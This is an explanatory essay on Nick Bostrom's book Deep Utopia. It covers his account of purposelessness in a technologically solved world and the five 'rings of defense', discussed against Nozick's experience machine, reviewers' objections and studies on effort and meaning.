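# Nick Bostrom's five rings of defense against purposelessness in Deep Utopia

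## The solved world and why it threatens purpose

The five rings of defense are five kinds of value that, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, human life could still hold if technology made human effort unnecessary. Bostrom describes them in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, a book that came out in March 2024. They defend against purposelessness: the worry that people with nothing they needed to do would have little to live for. The rings are:

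- pleasure, or positive hedonic valence (how good an experience feels)
- experience texture, the content of an experience apart from its pleasantness, such as the beauty a person sees or the truth a person grasps
- autotelic activity, which is activity worth doing for its own sake
- artificial purpose, a goal that someone adopts in order to have something to strive for, as in a game
- sociocultural entanglement, the ties to people, communities and traditions that call for a person's own effort

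Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*, examined how machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) instead supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use it well, and asks what the point of human existence would then be. He calls this the problem of utopia, meaning the problem that remains after people have dealt with all the others. Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*, a short review, includes this definition and his concession that "We appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe".

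### Five kinds of utopia

Bostrom sorts utopias by how much they free people from having to do things, and Smith lists the types in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*. The first is a governance and culture utopia, a society with better laws and customs, whether on feminist, Marxist or other lines. Most older utopian writing is of this kind. Scarcity and sickness remain in such places, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, but the government shares goods out fairly and everyone gets free medical care. In a post-scarcity utopia, resources are abundant, though people still have to work to put them to use. In a post-work utopia, nobody has to sell their labor. In a post-instrumental utopia, no practical end requires human effort. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't need a salary but still has to brush his own teeth, which he would not have to do in a post-instrumental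 utopia. The last type is plastic utopia, in which people can also reshape their own bodies and minds at will.

Post-instrumental and plastic utopia both presuppose technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has developed nearly every important technology that physics allows. *New Book Summary*, from To Summarise, describes it as close to the maximum possible control over nature, including the ability to modify one's own internal states, which Bostrom calls autopotency. With good government as well, the civilization reaches what Bostrom calls a solved world, where technology and institutions have dealt with practical problems.

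Some things stay scarce even in a solved world. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom imagined two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world; no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds land, which would be finite even if people settled space. But these shortages do not put people back to work. The owner of a 200-meter yacht may want a longer one but have no way to earn it, because AI does every job better and more cheaply and hardly any employer has a use for human labor.

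Some reviewers doubt that anyone could ever finish solving a world. Chace, who writes about AI, observes that every solved problem has so far exposed new ones, and expects this to continue. The reviewer at steve.blog (2024) argues that discovery has no ceiling because each idea recombines earlier ones, so the stock of possible ideas grows faster than anyone can work through it. That may well be right, but it does little for human purpose, because the threat comes from the gap between people and machines, not from a shortage of things to discover. In a passage from the book that the same reviewer quotes, Bostrom writes that even if the material never ran out, other minds and mechanisms "would far surpass ours" in how efficiently they found it.

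### Shallow and deep redundancy

Public debate about AI and work is mostly about what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs people for paid work. He allows for exceptions, and says in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) that there might be demand for human priests, prostitutes and politicians even if a machine had all the same abilities. Chace reports a similar exception from the book, for jobs in which customers want the practitioner to be conscious, and adds that conscious machines, if they arrive, would take those jobs too.

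Bostrom thinks people could live well in this condition. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book quotes him calling the problem "relatively superficial" and says he would remedy it with a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. The record so far suggests that people do not take up leisure on their own. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week, but the average in rich countries has fallen only from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40, according to The Economist. Bostrom's explanation is that "greed has triumphed over sloth", meaning that people took most of their productivity gains as consumption, much of it in competition with the neighbors. Under shallow redundancy people would no longer have that choice, because nobody could consume more by working more.

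Deep redundancy is the condition in which nobody needs people's effort for anything, leisure included. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes how Bostrom examines pastimes that people consider worthwhile in themselves and finds that much of their appeal depends on a practical result. People would no longer need to run to stay fit, for instance, if microscopic machines called nanobots conditioned their bodies during sleep. They would not need to study to learn if AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains. He makes similar arguments about shopping, gardening, collecting antiques and bringing up children. In a passage that Cuthbertson quotes in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom writes that an AI could be a perfect substitute for a parent, so that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

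Some of these possibilities are further off than others. Bostrom explained to Bi that to install a skill in a brain, a machine would have to read the present state of millions, billions or trillions of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. It would then have to interpret what they encode, work out changes that add the skill without damaging what is already there or altering the personality too much, and physically make those changes. Bostrom calls this a task for mature superintelligence and recommends reading and thinking in the meantime. The reviewer at steve.blog objects that Bostrom spends most of the book on a world where brains can be edited, even though AI will advance so much faster than biology that people will have to find meaning amid machine-made abundance long before then. Bostrom expects a shorter interval. He told Clearer Thinking that a solved and plastic world might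 come "perhaps not long after the machine intelligence transition".

Neither of them can say when it might happen. But the objection applies to only part of the list, because better AI alone, with no change to anyone's brain, could remove the practical reason to teach a child, advise a friend or confide in one. That could happen well before anyone can learn French by downloading it.

### The purpose problem

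From redundancy to purposelessness is a short argument. As Bostrom put it to Clearer Thinking, it runs roughly like this:

1. A person has a purpose when there is a worthwhile goal that the person can reach only by effort over some period of time, drawing on a range of abilities.
2. In a solved world almost every goal has a shortcut, which is to ask an AI.
3. Where there is a shortcut, the goal no longer calls for the person's effort.
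4. So people in a solved world have almost no purposes, and if purpose makes a life better, their lives are worse for the lack of it.

People can still make the effort. A runner can still run, but no longer needs to in order to stay fit. Bostrom claims shortcuts for a very wide range of goals but not for all, so any purposes that survive will have to come from outside that range. The conclusion also depends on the view that a life without purpose is a diminished one, which Bostrom attributes to "some people" without saying in the interview that they are right.

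Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and every human so far has lived under constraints like these. He asks whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs" or whether something else would give their lives structure. The comparison brings in a loss that the numbered argument leaves out. The need to pay rent gets people out of bed, brings them into contact with colleagues and gives their week an order, and people who never valued paying it could still lose all of that if the need disappeared.

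People in a plastic utopia could edit out boredom and despair, and Bostrom writes that mature neurotechnology could easily banish feelings of alienation. Alexander concludes that the utopians might feel happy and full of meaning, and the fear is that their feelings would be mistaken. Plasticity makes the problem worse by removing reasons to exercise and study, and hides it by removing the distress that might have followed. That leaves a question about value, namely whether a life can lack something important that the person living it does not miss.

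### The lectures and what they are for

Bostrom presents all of this as a story. Perlego's *Deep Utopia* (2024) lists six chapters, running from Monday to Saturday, in which an older version of Bostrom gives a week of lectures. Students interrupt with questions, which Alexander takes to be Bostrom's way of playing devil's advocate. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, discuss the lectures afterwards, and handouts and fables appear in between. Rhett Morgan, who interviewed Bostrom for Kirkus Reviews, explains that the form let Bostrom keep some distance from his own ideas and attack them from different sides.

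Bostrom assumes that humanity has already come through the most dangerous part of reaching a solved world. He names three problems that stand in the way. The first is alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want. The second is governance, which includes keeping people from using those systems for war and oppression. The third is the treatment of digital minds that may have moral status. He sets these problems aside to ask "What then?", but insists that most of humanity's attention should go to reaching a solved world.

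He has two reasons for asking so early. First, he thinks civilization is approaching a point at which it will have to choose what kind of future it wants. Some group, perhaps in an AI laboratory or a government, may have to deliberate about that choice, and he told Clearer Thinking that the book's "secret purpose" is to give such a group something to read beforehand. Second, the idea of deep utopia can serve as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator" for values, using extreme conditions to reveal what they consist of, as physicists do with matter. For example, parents are ordinarily both useful to their children and loving. If we imagine that they are no longer useful, we can ask how much their love is worth on its own.

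The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, finds the question hard to care about. Hanson argues that values have changed a great deal in a few centuries, so whoever lives in anything like a solved world will probably not share the values of Bostrom and people like him. This objection weakens the book as advice for the far future, but not its use of the solved world as a particle accelerator for studying the values people have now.

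Bostrom does not argue very hard for the scheme. He told Clearer Thinking that he meant the book as an experience that would put readers in a position to think for themselves, not as a thesis with an argument for it. He is "ultimately optimistic" about life in a post-instrumental world, but denies trying to sell it. In the story, a dean cuts off the Saturday lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life.

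Hammerton mostly enjoyed the experiment but finds the lack of a conventional conclusion "especially jarring". Bostrom gives his reasons for asking in the opening pages but never returns to them or says what the discussion has gained. Hammerton expects many readers to remain unconvinced that deep redundancy deserves such extensive attention. The complaint seems fair. Although Bostrom is modest about a thesis, he should still say what the exercise found. Without that, the rings are a list of candidates that readers have to assess for themselves.

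### How the rings stack

The rings follow a logical order. In the podcast, Bostrom starts from "an empty slate" and adds one positive good at a time. He leaves out even the removal of disease and suffering, which he thinks might be reason enough for utopia. Pleasure by itself can be a feeling about nothing, and experience texture gives it an object. Someone who only contemplates is still passive, so autotelic activity comes next. Activity may be pleasant and absorbing without aiming at anything hard to reach, so artificial purpose adds a goal and the striving toward it. People make up these goals for themselves, whereas sociocultural entanglement can supply a natural purpose, meaning a reason to act that they did not invent just to have one.

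These goods answer the purpose problem in different ways. A defender of utopia who relies on pleasure, experience texture and autotelic activity can accept the whole argument and reply that purpose is only one good among several. Someone who relies on artificial purpose or sociocultural entanglement disputes the claim about shortcuts by pointing to goals that no shortcut would reach. For example, a game's rules may forbid the shortcut, or someone may want a particular person to do a task.

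Alexander reads the sequence as replies to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. Wireheading, which means producing bliss by acting directly on the brain, is the fallback if everything else fails. For the many people who feel that wireheading is cheating, Bostrom offers the appreciation of art and science. Those who want drama and a chance of failure can have sports and games, and those who insist on making a difference to somebody can have ties to other people. The strictest can have religious rituals, which no robot can perform on a believer's behalf.

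It matters which account is right if a ring fails, for example because natural purposes turn out to be rare or contrived. If Bostrom is adding up goods, the utopians lose one of five and keep the rest. If he is answering Alexander's strictest objector, they have nothing left that counts, because that objector never accepted the bliss or the games. The name "rings of defense" suits Alexander's version, since a defense implies an attacker. But Bostrom's own words in the interview suggest that he is adding up goods. He says of pleasure and experience texture that "we can put those in the bank", and only then asks what else a utopia could contain.

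## Pleasure, rich experience and activity for its own sake

### Pleasure

A person whom nobody needs can still feel pleasure, and at technological maturity better drugs or direct action on the brain could make it far stronger than anything people feel now. Bostrom conceded on the Clearer Thinking podcast that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite", but he thinks it might be the most important single good in a utopia.

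Bostrom (2008) had made the case with more feeling in *Letter from Utopia*, which he writes in the voice of the reader's possible future self. The letter asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love or in prayer. The future self says that its own life is as far beyond that moment as the real sun is beyond the word "sun" written in yellow ink, and that tears of gratitude for such a feeling would be enough to flood rivers.

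Many people find the prospect of wireheading repellent. Bostrom says they picture a junkie sprawled on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room, with nothing going on except the pleasure. But the squalor and ruined health come with the drugs that exist today. Alexander reports Bostrom's view that wireheading disgusts people because the closest things they know are tawdry and shallow, and that a good version would be neither. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of Einstein's first glimpse of relativity. This answers the objection about squalor, but not the complaint that nothing is going on except the pleasure.

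Some of the distaste may come from judging the life as a spectator. Alexander is not sure he could write a story about deep utopians whose lives outsiders would recognize as happy and meaningful, and he considers this a fair test of Bostrom's vision. But stories depend on trouble, which people usually want to escape. A life can be very good to live even if it is dull to watch, so the difficulty of writing such a story is weak evidence against the life.

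Another, more practical objection is that bad feelings are useful. People born unable to feel pain often have health problems as a result. Bostrom's answer, quoted in Peter McCluskey's review of the book on the Bayesian Investor blog, is an "exoskin" of sensors too thin to see or feel. If the wearer touches a hot plate, the exoskin contracts the muscles to withdraw the hand, without causing pain. Permanent bliss would need a substitute like this for every useful kind of discomfort, including social discomfort, which seems much harder to replace than the pain of a burn. In the letter, Bostrom warns that all emotions have a function and advises people to be cautious about engineering paradise until they have the wisdom to do it right.

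Bostrom's remaining argument is that people who look down on this sort of hedonism have not tried it. He thinks they might easily change their minds if they sampled the pleasure available at technological maturity. Levin (2024) gives a reason for caution in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*. Levin draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one whose value people cannot know until they have had it and which may change what they care about. Levin argues that people cannot rationally be confident that life without aging would be better, and that its critics cannot show it would be worse. If the same goes for bliss, neither Bostrom nor his critics can be confident about its value without having felt it. Even sampling it might not settle the matter, because it could win people over by altering their judgment.

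Bostrom offers a partial reply in the letter, where he says that the transformation can be gradual, with no point at which anyone has to jump off a precipice. People could then compare each new state with one they still remember, which would give them some basis for choosing, though their judgment could still drift along the way.

### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the most famous test of whether good feelings are enough. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached and believes that it is all really happening. Every two years the person comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to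 stay out to look after them. Nozick expects readers to refuse, and suggests why:

- People want to do certain things, as well as to have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty.
- They want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Nozick's experience machine argument is aimed at hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bostrom does not need that theory, because he says that pleasure may be the most important good and then adds others to it. Nozick could agree with him on this point, since in a second version of the thought experiment, from 1989, he allows that happiness may be "precious, perhaps even preeminent" while remaining one important thing among several.

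Philosophers long treated Nozick's experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, but that verdict is now in doubt. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality has value for its own sake. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's 1974 case to students, 84% refused to plug in. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the case rules out, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

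People may also prefer whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already on a machine and could leave it. Only 13% chose to leave when the real life outside was a prisoner's, and about 54% did in a neutral version, well below Weijers's 84%. Weijers then asked about a stranger who had spent half a lifetime plugged in, and 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. These results weaken the inference but do not show that reality is worthless, because a bias toward the status quo could distort the answers of people inside the machine as much as those of people outside it.

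Crisp has proposed a version that avoids this bias, in which readers compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one on a machine. Most people seem to think the real one is better. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that they are responding to the good the real life does for others, not to how good it is for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody can be certain hedonism is true, so if two lives are equally pleasant, it makes sense to choose the real one just in case. The preference therefore shows that reality may matter, but not that it is worth giving up much pleasure for.

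The case closest to Bostrom's first ring is the "experience pill", a variant of the experience machine that raises pleasure without changing how the world looks. Hindriks and Douven found that 53% of people would accept the pill, while 29% would accept the machine. A person who took the pill would still see real friends and know where they were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the pill instead tests whether feelings ought to suit the situation. A man who felt ecstatic at his daughter's funeral would be in full contact with reality, but something would still be wrong. Nozick similarly ends the 1989 version by saying that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to".

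The later rings can answer much of this. Experience texture gives people something to take pleasure in. Autotelic activity lets them do things as well as feel them, and a person who thinks and acts has a character, which someone floating in a tank may not. Sociocultural entanglement connects them to other real people, and Nozick thinks people want to share reality with others.

Robert Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces any result in the world that its user would have produced. The AI in a solved world is much like this machine, because it can do whatever people were going to do. Pleasure and contemplation will not satisfy a person who wants to have made the difference themselves.

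A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre calls the objection a distraction, on the grounds that it is hard to see why being in the real world matters. According to the post, the important question, which is also Bostrom's, is what besides pleasure might increase well-being, whether or not the world is real.

### Experience texture

Bostrom next adds experience texture, such as enjoying beauty, understanding truths and admiring goodness. He points out that in some traditional pictures of heaven, the blessed contemplate perfect goodness in the form of God and feel love and happiness as a result. Their experience combines what they contemplate with an emotional response to it. He told Clearer Thinking that a solved world could have both to an extremely high degree.

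People could also enhance their minds to appreciate more than they can now. In the letter, Bostrom asks readers to imagine a world without music, and then to wonder what else they are missing because they lack the capacity to perceive it. The Independent mentions natural beauty and quantum physics as things that cognitive enhancement might help people appreciate. Alexander imagines utopians with the refinement of the American literary critic Harold Bloom, and then with minds able to appreciate art as far beyond present-day people as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

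Texture may not be a separate good from pleasure. Beauty and understanding may just be sources of better pleasure, as John Stuart Mill thought when he ranked some pleasures above others. Nozick objects that this view still makes pleasure the only thing that matters and merely sorts it into grades. One test is to imagine two people who feel equally blissful for a century, one while looking at a blank wall and the other while coming to understand how life began. Anyone who thinks the second person's century went better is counting texture as a good of its own.

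The philosopher Richard Kraut would probably agree. In a manuscript for the Tanner Lectures, Kraut (2024) argues that a life goes well because of its experiences, including intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment. He doubts that knowledge or love has value apart from conscious life, because people have at best a small share of these goods when they are asleep. This supports Bostrom's second ring but also exposes a gap in it. In an example close to one of Nozick's, a person feels loved by a family that secretly despises them, and the experience feels the same as if the love were real.

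Bostrom's examples are less vulnerable to this objection than Kraut's. Understanding a truth requires it to be true, and a person in Nozick's experience machine who followed a valid proof would really have followed it. Beauty may not depend on reality in the same way, but someone who admires a friend's goodness can be badly mistaken about the friend.

### Whether the interesting things run out

Pleasure does not wear out if technology can keep renewing it. Interest seems harder to sustain, because it often depends on novelty and utopians might live for a very long time. Levin discusses two critics of life extension who think this problem cannot be solved. Leon Kass holds that life without aging and death would inevitably be boring. Hans Jonas argues that people who lived forever would either lose their past, and their identity with it, or live only in the past and have no real present. Levin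 thinks neither critic can justify being so certain.

Utopians could edit out the feeling of boredom, so Bostrom asks how objectively boring their lives would be. He observes that interest declines even within a normal lifespan. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the lecturer admits that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to his students as a toy xylophone was when they turned one. Adults learn proportionally less than babies do, but operating at a more sophisticated level may compensate for this.

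That compensation could eventually stop. Bostrom grants that the supply of profound truths within human reach might be limited, and that someone might use up what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. He then considers a nice cup of tea. It never delivers the intense flash of value that an epiphany does, but the 162,330th cup, on a drinker's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century before, and "you can always put another kettle on". (That comes to a little over two cups a day from birth.)

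The tea works as an example because its value doesn't depend on novelty. It shows that a very long life could stay good, but not that it could stay interesting, so it offers little comfort to someone who wants endless discovery.

Bostrom suggests that AI could produce new art faster than anyone could get through it, though he is unsure whether a billion-year life would exhaust all possible art. If it did, people could change their criteria for what is interesting and learn to appreciate finer differences. He also told Bi that "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity", so people with very long lives might save some mysteries for special occasions, like bottles of champagne from a rare year. He compares life after growth has stopped to a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps making new patterns within fixed rules.

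Saving up mysteries only delays running out of them, and it requires people not to ask an AI for the answers. Changing the criteria for what is interesting is more doubtful. People who learn finer distinctions, as wine tasters do, can find more of interest in what was there all along, but lowering the standard makes people easier to please without making the world more interesting. Alexander reports that Bostrom defends the move by arguing that art's role here is to satisfy people that they are not cheating, which it can do without being interesting itself. That helps people whose only worry was wireheading, but not those who care about interestingness in its own right.

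Bostrom spends many pages on these questions, and they convinced McCluskey of "my confusion regarding what interestingness I value". The confusion is understandable, because something can be interesting because it is new to one person, because it is new to the world, or because it repays attention however often people return to it. In an enormous population, almost nothing one person thinks or does will be new to the world, but much of it can still be new to that person. A reviewer quoted on Overcoming Bias complains that the book surveys all the possible answers about what keeps life interesting and makes no specific predictions. A prediction might be too much to ask for, but Bostrom could have said which kind of interest a good life needs.

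### Autotelic activity

Many kinds of activity can be worth doing for their own sake. Smith mentions a friend of Bostrom's who writes papers on many topics, attends all kinds of conferences and never seems bored. For people who do get bored, Bostrom suggests building sandcastles, bird watching and witty banter. He also sees some value in brawling, overeating and sleeping late, which may not make for the best life but could be much better than deprivation or endless work under a cruel boss.

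Kraut places the value of doing these things in the sense of accomplishment, but a machine could supply that sense without any accomplishment. Nozick asked in 1974, in parentheses, why doing them should add anything to experiencing them, but he did not pursue the question. In 1989 he came closer to an answer. It seemed to him that a person on the machine would not make any choices, whereas people want to explore reality, respond to what they find and create something new. A perfect replay of a conversation contains every pleasure of the original, but the person inside it cannot decide what to say next. A hedonist can reply that people merely enjoy the feeling of deciding, but the argument at least identifies choice as something that even the most vivid experience leaves out.

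If the value of an activity lies in doing it, the activity keeps that value even when a machine can do it better. Someone who hires a better singer gets better music but has not sung. Parenting is different because a child's welfare depends on how well it is done, whereas an amateur's singing harms no one. Nozick suggests that people may want to live ("an active verb") in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for them.

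How well autotelic activities protect against purposelessness depends on how many things people do for their own sake, and many pastimes don't qualify, as Davis reported in Arena Magazine. A simple test is whether people would continue if they could get the result without the activity. Bird watching passes easily. Going to the gym fails for anyone who only wants to be fit, and gardening passes for people who like digging but fails for those who only want tomatoes. Utopians could edit themselves to love digging, but they would still need a reason to choose it over everything else they could learn to love.

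In the August 2024 interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom treats activity and artificial purpose as a single step. He asks why utopians couldn't engage in activities that are valuable in themselves, and proposes that they create artificial purposes to make those activities possible. The named list of five rings separates them, with good reason, because some activities don't need an artificial purpose. A stroll or a chat needs no target or rule against shortcuts, whereas a golfer has to want the ball in the hole and refuse to carry it there. Without artificial purposes, people in a solved world could still fill their days with worthwhile activities, but few would be difficult.

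## Purposes people invent and purposes other people give them

### How an artificial purpose works

Bostrom used golf to explain artificial purpose to Clearer Thinking. Nobody needs a ball to go into 18 holes in sequence, and anyone who did could carry it to each hole and drop it in. Golfers adopt the goal anyway and add the restriction that they may move the ball only with a club, which Bostrom calls "this little inconvenient implement". The restriction is part of the goal, so someone who carries the ball to the hole is no longer playing golf.

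In notation that is not Bostrom's, most practical goals have the form "reach state S", and any means will do. An artificial purpose has the form "reach state S using only means in set M". In golf, S is a round finished in few strokes, and M contains only the player's own strokes with a club. An AI could easily reach S, but it cannot make the player's own strokes, so a player who delegates the round to a machine does not achieve the goal. M must also exclude help that comes before the first stroke, such as a machine installing a perfect swing in the player's brain.

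People already refuse shortcuts in this way. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander points out that someone can hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, but everyone knows this is cheating. Utopians would have many more shortcuts, but they could refuse them for the same reason. Hammerton reports Bostrom's suggestion that AI could design tasks to stretch people's enhanced abilities, so they would not have to invent every challenge themselves.

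A football match shows how this differs from autotelic activity. A midfielder who loves running and passing could enjoy both in a kickabout where nobody counts the goals. Wanting to win gives her a target she can miss. If her team plays beautifully but loses 3–0, she has had the activity in full and still failed in her purpose. She can also achieve that purpose by winning after ninety minutes of dull defending, with little of the play she loves. Someone who thinks a good life needs striving, with some chance of failure, will want the match as well as the kickabout.

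### Sport at technological maturity

Alexander doubts that sport would survive the technology of a deep utopia. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training, and the sport stays exciting because nobody fully understands either. Any newcomer might have a hidden talent or discover a better way to train. Alexander imagines a computer that could use a person's genes and training plan to predict, without error, exactly how much they would lift after one year or two. Only a few people with the best genes would have a chance, and they would compete to follow the ideal regimen most faithfully. In his example, one contender loses the gold medal to another after missing a training session for a parent's funeral.

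Prediction would do more damage to contests than to goals that people set for themselves. A woman who wants to lift 100 kilograms with her own muscles still has to train, even if she knows the date she will succeed. But she would lose the suspense, and if she can fail only by giving up, her goal starts to resemble a chore. Prediction would do less damage to games that involve more chance. Alexander concedes that baseball and soccer would be harder to solve, because a model might give one team a 78.6% chance of winning and still be unable to predict the gusts of wind.

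Alexander also worries about fairness. If athletes have robot bodies, the richest will buy the best body and win. Genetic engineering would give the rich a similar advantage with biological bodies, and even without it, parents who wanted a star athlete could find out exactly whom to marry. Sports authorities would have to police all this, and he thinks they would struggle even to define an unfair advantage, and so to agree on what belongs in M.

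That would be a serious problem for championships, but organizers could solve it with a rule, such as giving every player an identical body for the event. The rule would be arbitrary, but so is the rule that golfers must use clubs. The problem doesn't arise for someone who climbs alone, because there are no competitors to treat fairly.

Danger is harder to arrange, because some climbers may feel that Everest counts only if they could die there, with no machines standing by to rescue them. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without utopian technology. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book and regrets that Bostrom did not develop it. He asks what should happen if a dying climber shouts that she has changed her mind. A safe word agreed on beforehand would mean that rescue was available after all, but without one, society must decide whether to let people go where nobody will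 save them. Alexander adds that disputes like this could preserve politics as a source of meaning.

Bostrom takes the idea further by imagining villages where people do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn fails, and simulations in which someone lives as Napoleon with little or no memory of utopia. These proposals are meant to give people goals they cannot drop at will, which games lack. A tired golfer can go home because she took up her goal voluntarily, but a farmer who will starve without a harvest cannot decide that it no longer matters.

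### Evidence that effort feels meaningful

Effort can feel worthwhile even when its goal does not matter. *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) describes research by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht in which people saw more purpose and meaning in objectively meaningless tasks when the researchers made the tasks harder. Meaning seems to rise with difficulty up to a point, then fall when the task becomes overwhelming. People also find prose they wrote themselves more meaningful than prose ChatGPT helped them write, and they ask for as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished version written with ChatGPT.

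To test what happens when a machine takes over the effort, researchers at Penn State and the University of Southern California gave 269 people writing tasks from their own occupations, according to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Some wrote without AI, some wrote a draft and then refined it with AI, and some copied text that AI had generated. The trade publication HR Dive reports that copying lowered people's sense of ownership by 20% and the meaningfulness of the work by 10%, compared with unaided writing. The loss of meaningfulness persisted when they went back to writing without AI. Yet people who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome. This fits Bostrom's decision to treat pleasure and purpose as separate goods, since copying raised enjoyment while lowering meaningfulness, which is close to purpose.

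Merely believing that a machine has done a task can make it feel less meaningful. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) surveyed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, asking for help with a slogan to encourage healthier drinking habits. Participants at first rated the task about 5 out of 7 for meaningfulness, according to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*. Everyone then read the same three slogans, but the researchers told half of them that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had. Those who believed AI had written them found the task modestly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own.

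The slogan experiment is stronger evidence for the purpose problem than against Bostrom's answer to it. People want a slogan for its effect on drinkers, so they have a reason to stop trying when a machine can write a good one. Golfers know from the start that nobody needs the result, so a capable machine doesn't give them the same reason to stop.

The research on pointless tasks is more encouraging for artificial purpose, but its participants live in a world where effort usually makes a difference. Zohar and colleagues suggest that people take effort as a sign that their actions matter. In a solved world that sign would usually be false, and people who grew up there might never learn to connect hard work with meaning. The experiments also measure a feeling that utopians could produce directly in the brain, so having the feeling does not show whether a life spent on difficult games is worth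 much.

Effort also tends to be unpleasant. In a meta-analysis of 170 studies with 4,670 participants, David (2024) found that people tend to feel worse the more mental effort they exert. Utopians could remove this unpleasantness, and Bostrom imagines them greatly enjoying their games. But Zohar and colleagues argue that suffering and difficulty are often what make life meaningful. If they are right, purely pleasurable effort might not feel meaningful, so the first ring would weaken the fourth.

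### What other people can ask for

Bostrom concedes that the purposes in games are "fake purposes in some sense", since nobody really needs the ball in the hole. To show that a solved world could contain real ones, he described to Clearer Thinking a case with two people, A and B:

1. A cares about B and wants B to have what B wants.
2. B wants A to do a certain thing personally.
3. If a machine does it, B does not get what B wants.
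4. So A can achieve A's own goal only by doing the thing.

This has the same form as golf, with A's own effort as the only means in M. But a golfer accepts the limit for the sake of the game, while A's limit comes from the wishes of someone A already cares about. Bostrom therefore counts this purpose as natural.

If a convincing robot did A's task, B might feel satisfied but would not have got what B wanted. Similarly, Bostrom told Bi that even if a robot replaced a parent so well that nobody noticed, the original relationship would have ended.

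Cuthbertson mentions two everyday examples, a handmade gift that expresses a particular feeling and a child's drawing for its parents. An AI could not improve on the drawing because the parents want that child to have drawn it. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, added that if a friend asks you to give a wedding speech and you read out something an AI wrote, you have let the friend down even if the speech is good. Bostrom agreed and said such cases are "fairly ubiquitous". He added that some traditions would lapse if people built robots to perform the rituals.

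People do seem to want this kind of personal effort. In six studies reported in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Scott Claessens and colleagues asked 3,935 British participants to judge people who used AI for various tasks. Participants thought people who used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows were lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even if they were open about it and had good reasons. They were far less critical of people who used AI to write code or organize a schedule.

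People may need to do less for one another than this suggests. In *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*, the Harvard philosopher Quinn White says of wedding vows, "What makes it mine to say is that I say it". On that view, the groom has to speak his vow and mean it, but someone else can write it. No robot could take his place, but speaking the vow would take him only a minute, too little effort to count as a purpose in Bostrom's sense. Bringing up a child or caring for a partner for decades would qualify, but many of the smaller things people want from each other in person would not.

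### Preferences made to order

Bostrom also suggests that people could give purposes to their friends. Someone could adopt a preference that a friend do something, or arrange to be happier if the friend did it. A friend who cared about that person would then have "an actual real purpose". He admits that the bare example, with two friends called A and B, is "a bit hokey perhaps".

Alexander calls solutions like this "a little gimmicky". In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and has her brain altered to make her sad if willpower isn't enough. This lets both of them make a difference, since the climber can save her from sadness and she gives the climber something to do.

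The trouble with this arrangement is that if the climber wants her to be happy, he can ask her to have the alteration reversed, which is much easier than climbing Everest. Her only reason to refuse would be that he would then have nothing to do. By contrast, a mother who wants a drawing from her daughter wants it because of what her daughter means to her, and would want it even if the daughter had plenty of other things to do. So a preference gives someone else a natural purpose if the person who has it would still have it when nobody lacked purposes.

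Some of Alexander's own examples pass. A hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and her reason was not to keep them busy. He also mentions the World Cup as a more natural version of the Everest pledge. Supporters would want their country to win even if the players had plenty of other purposes. The players took up football as a game, which gives them an artificial purpose, but they also have a natural one because millions of people care about the result.

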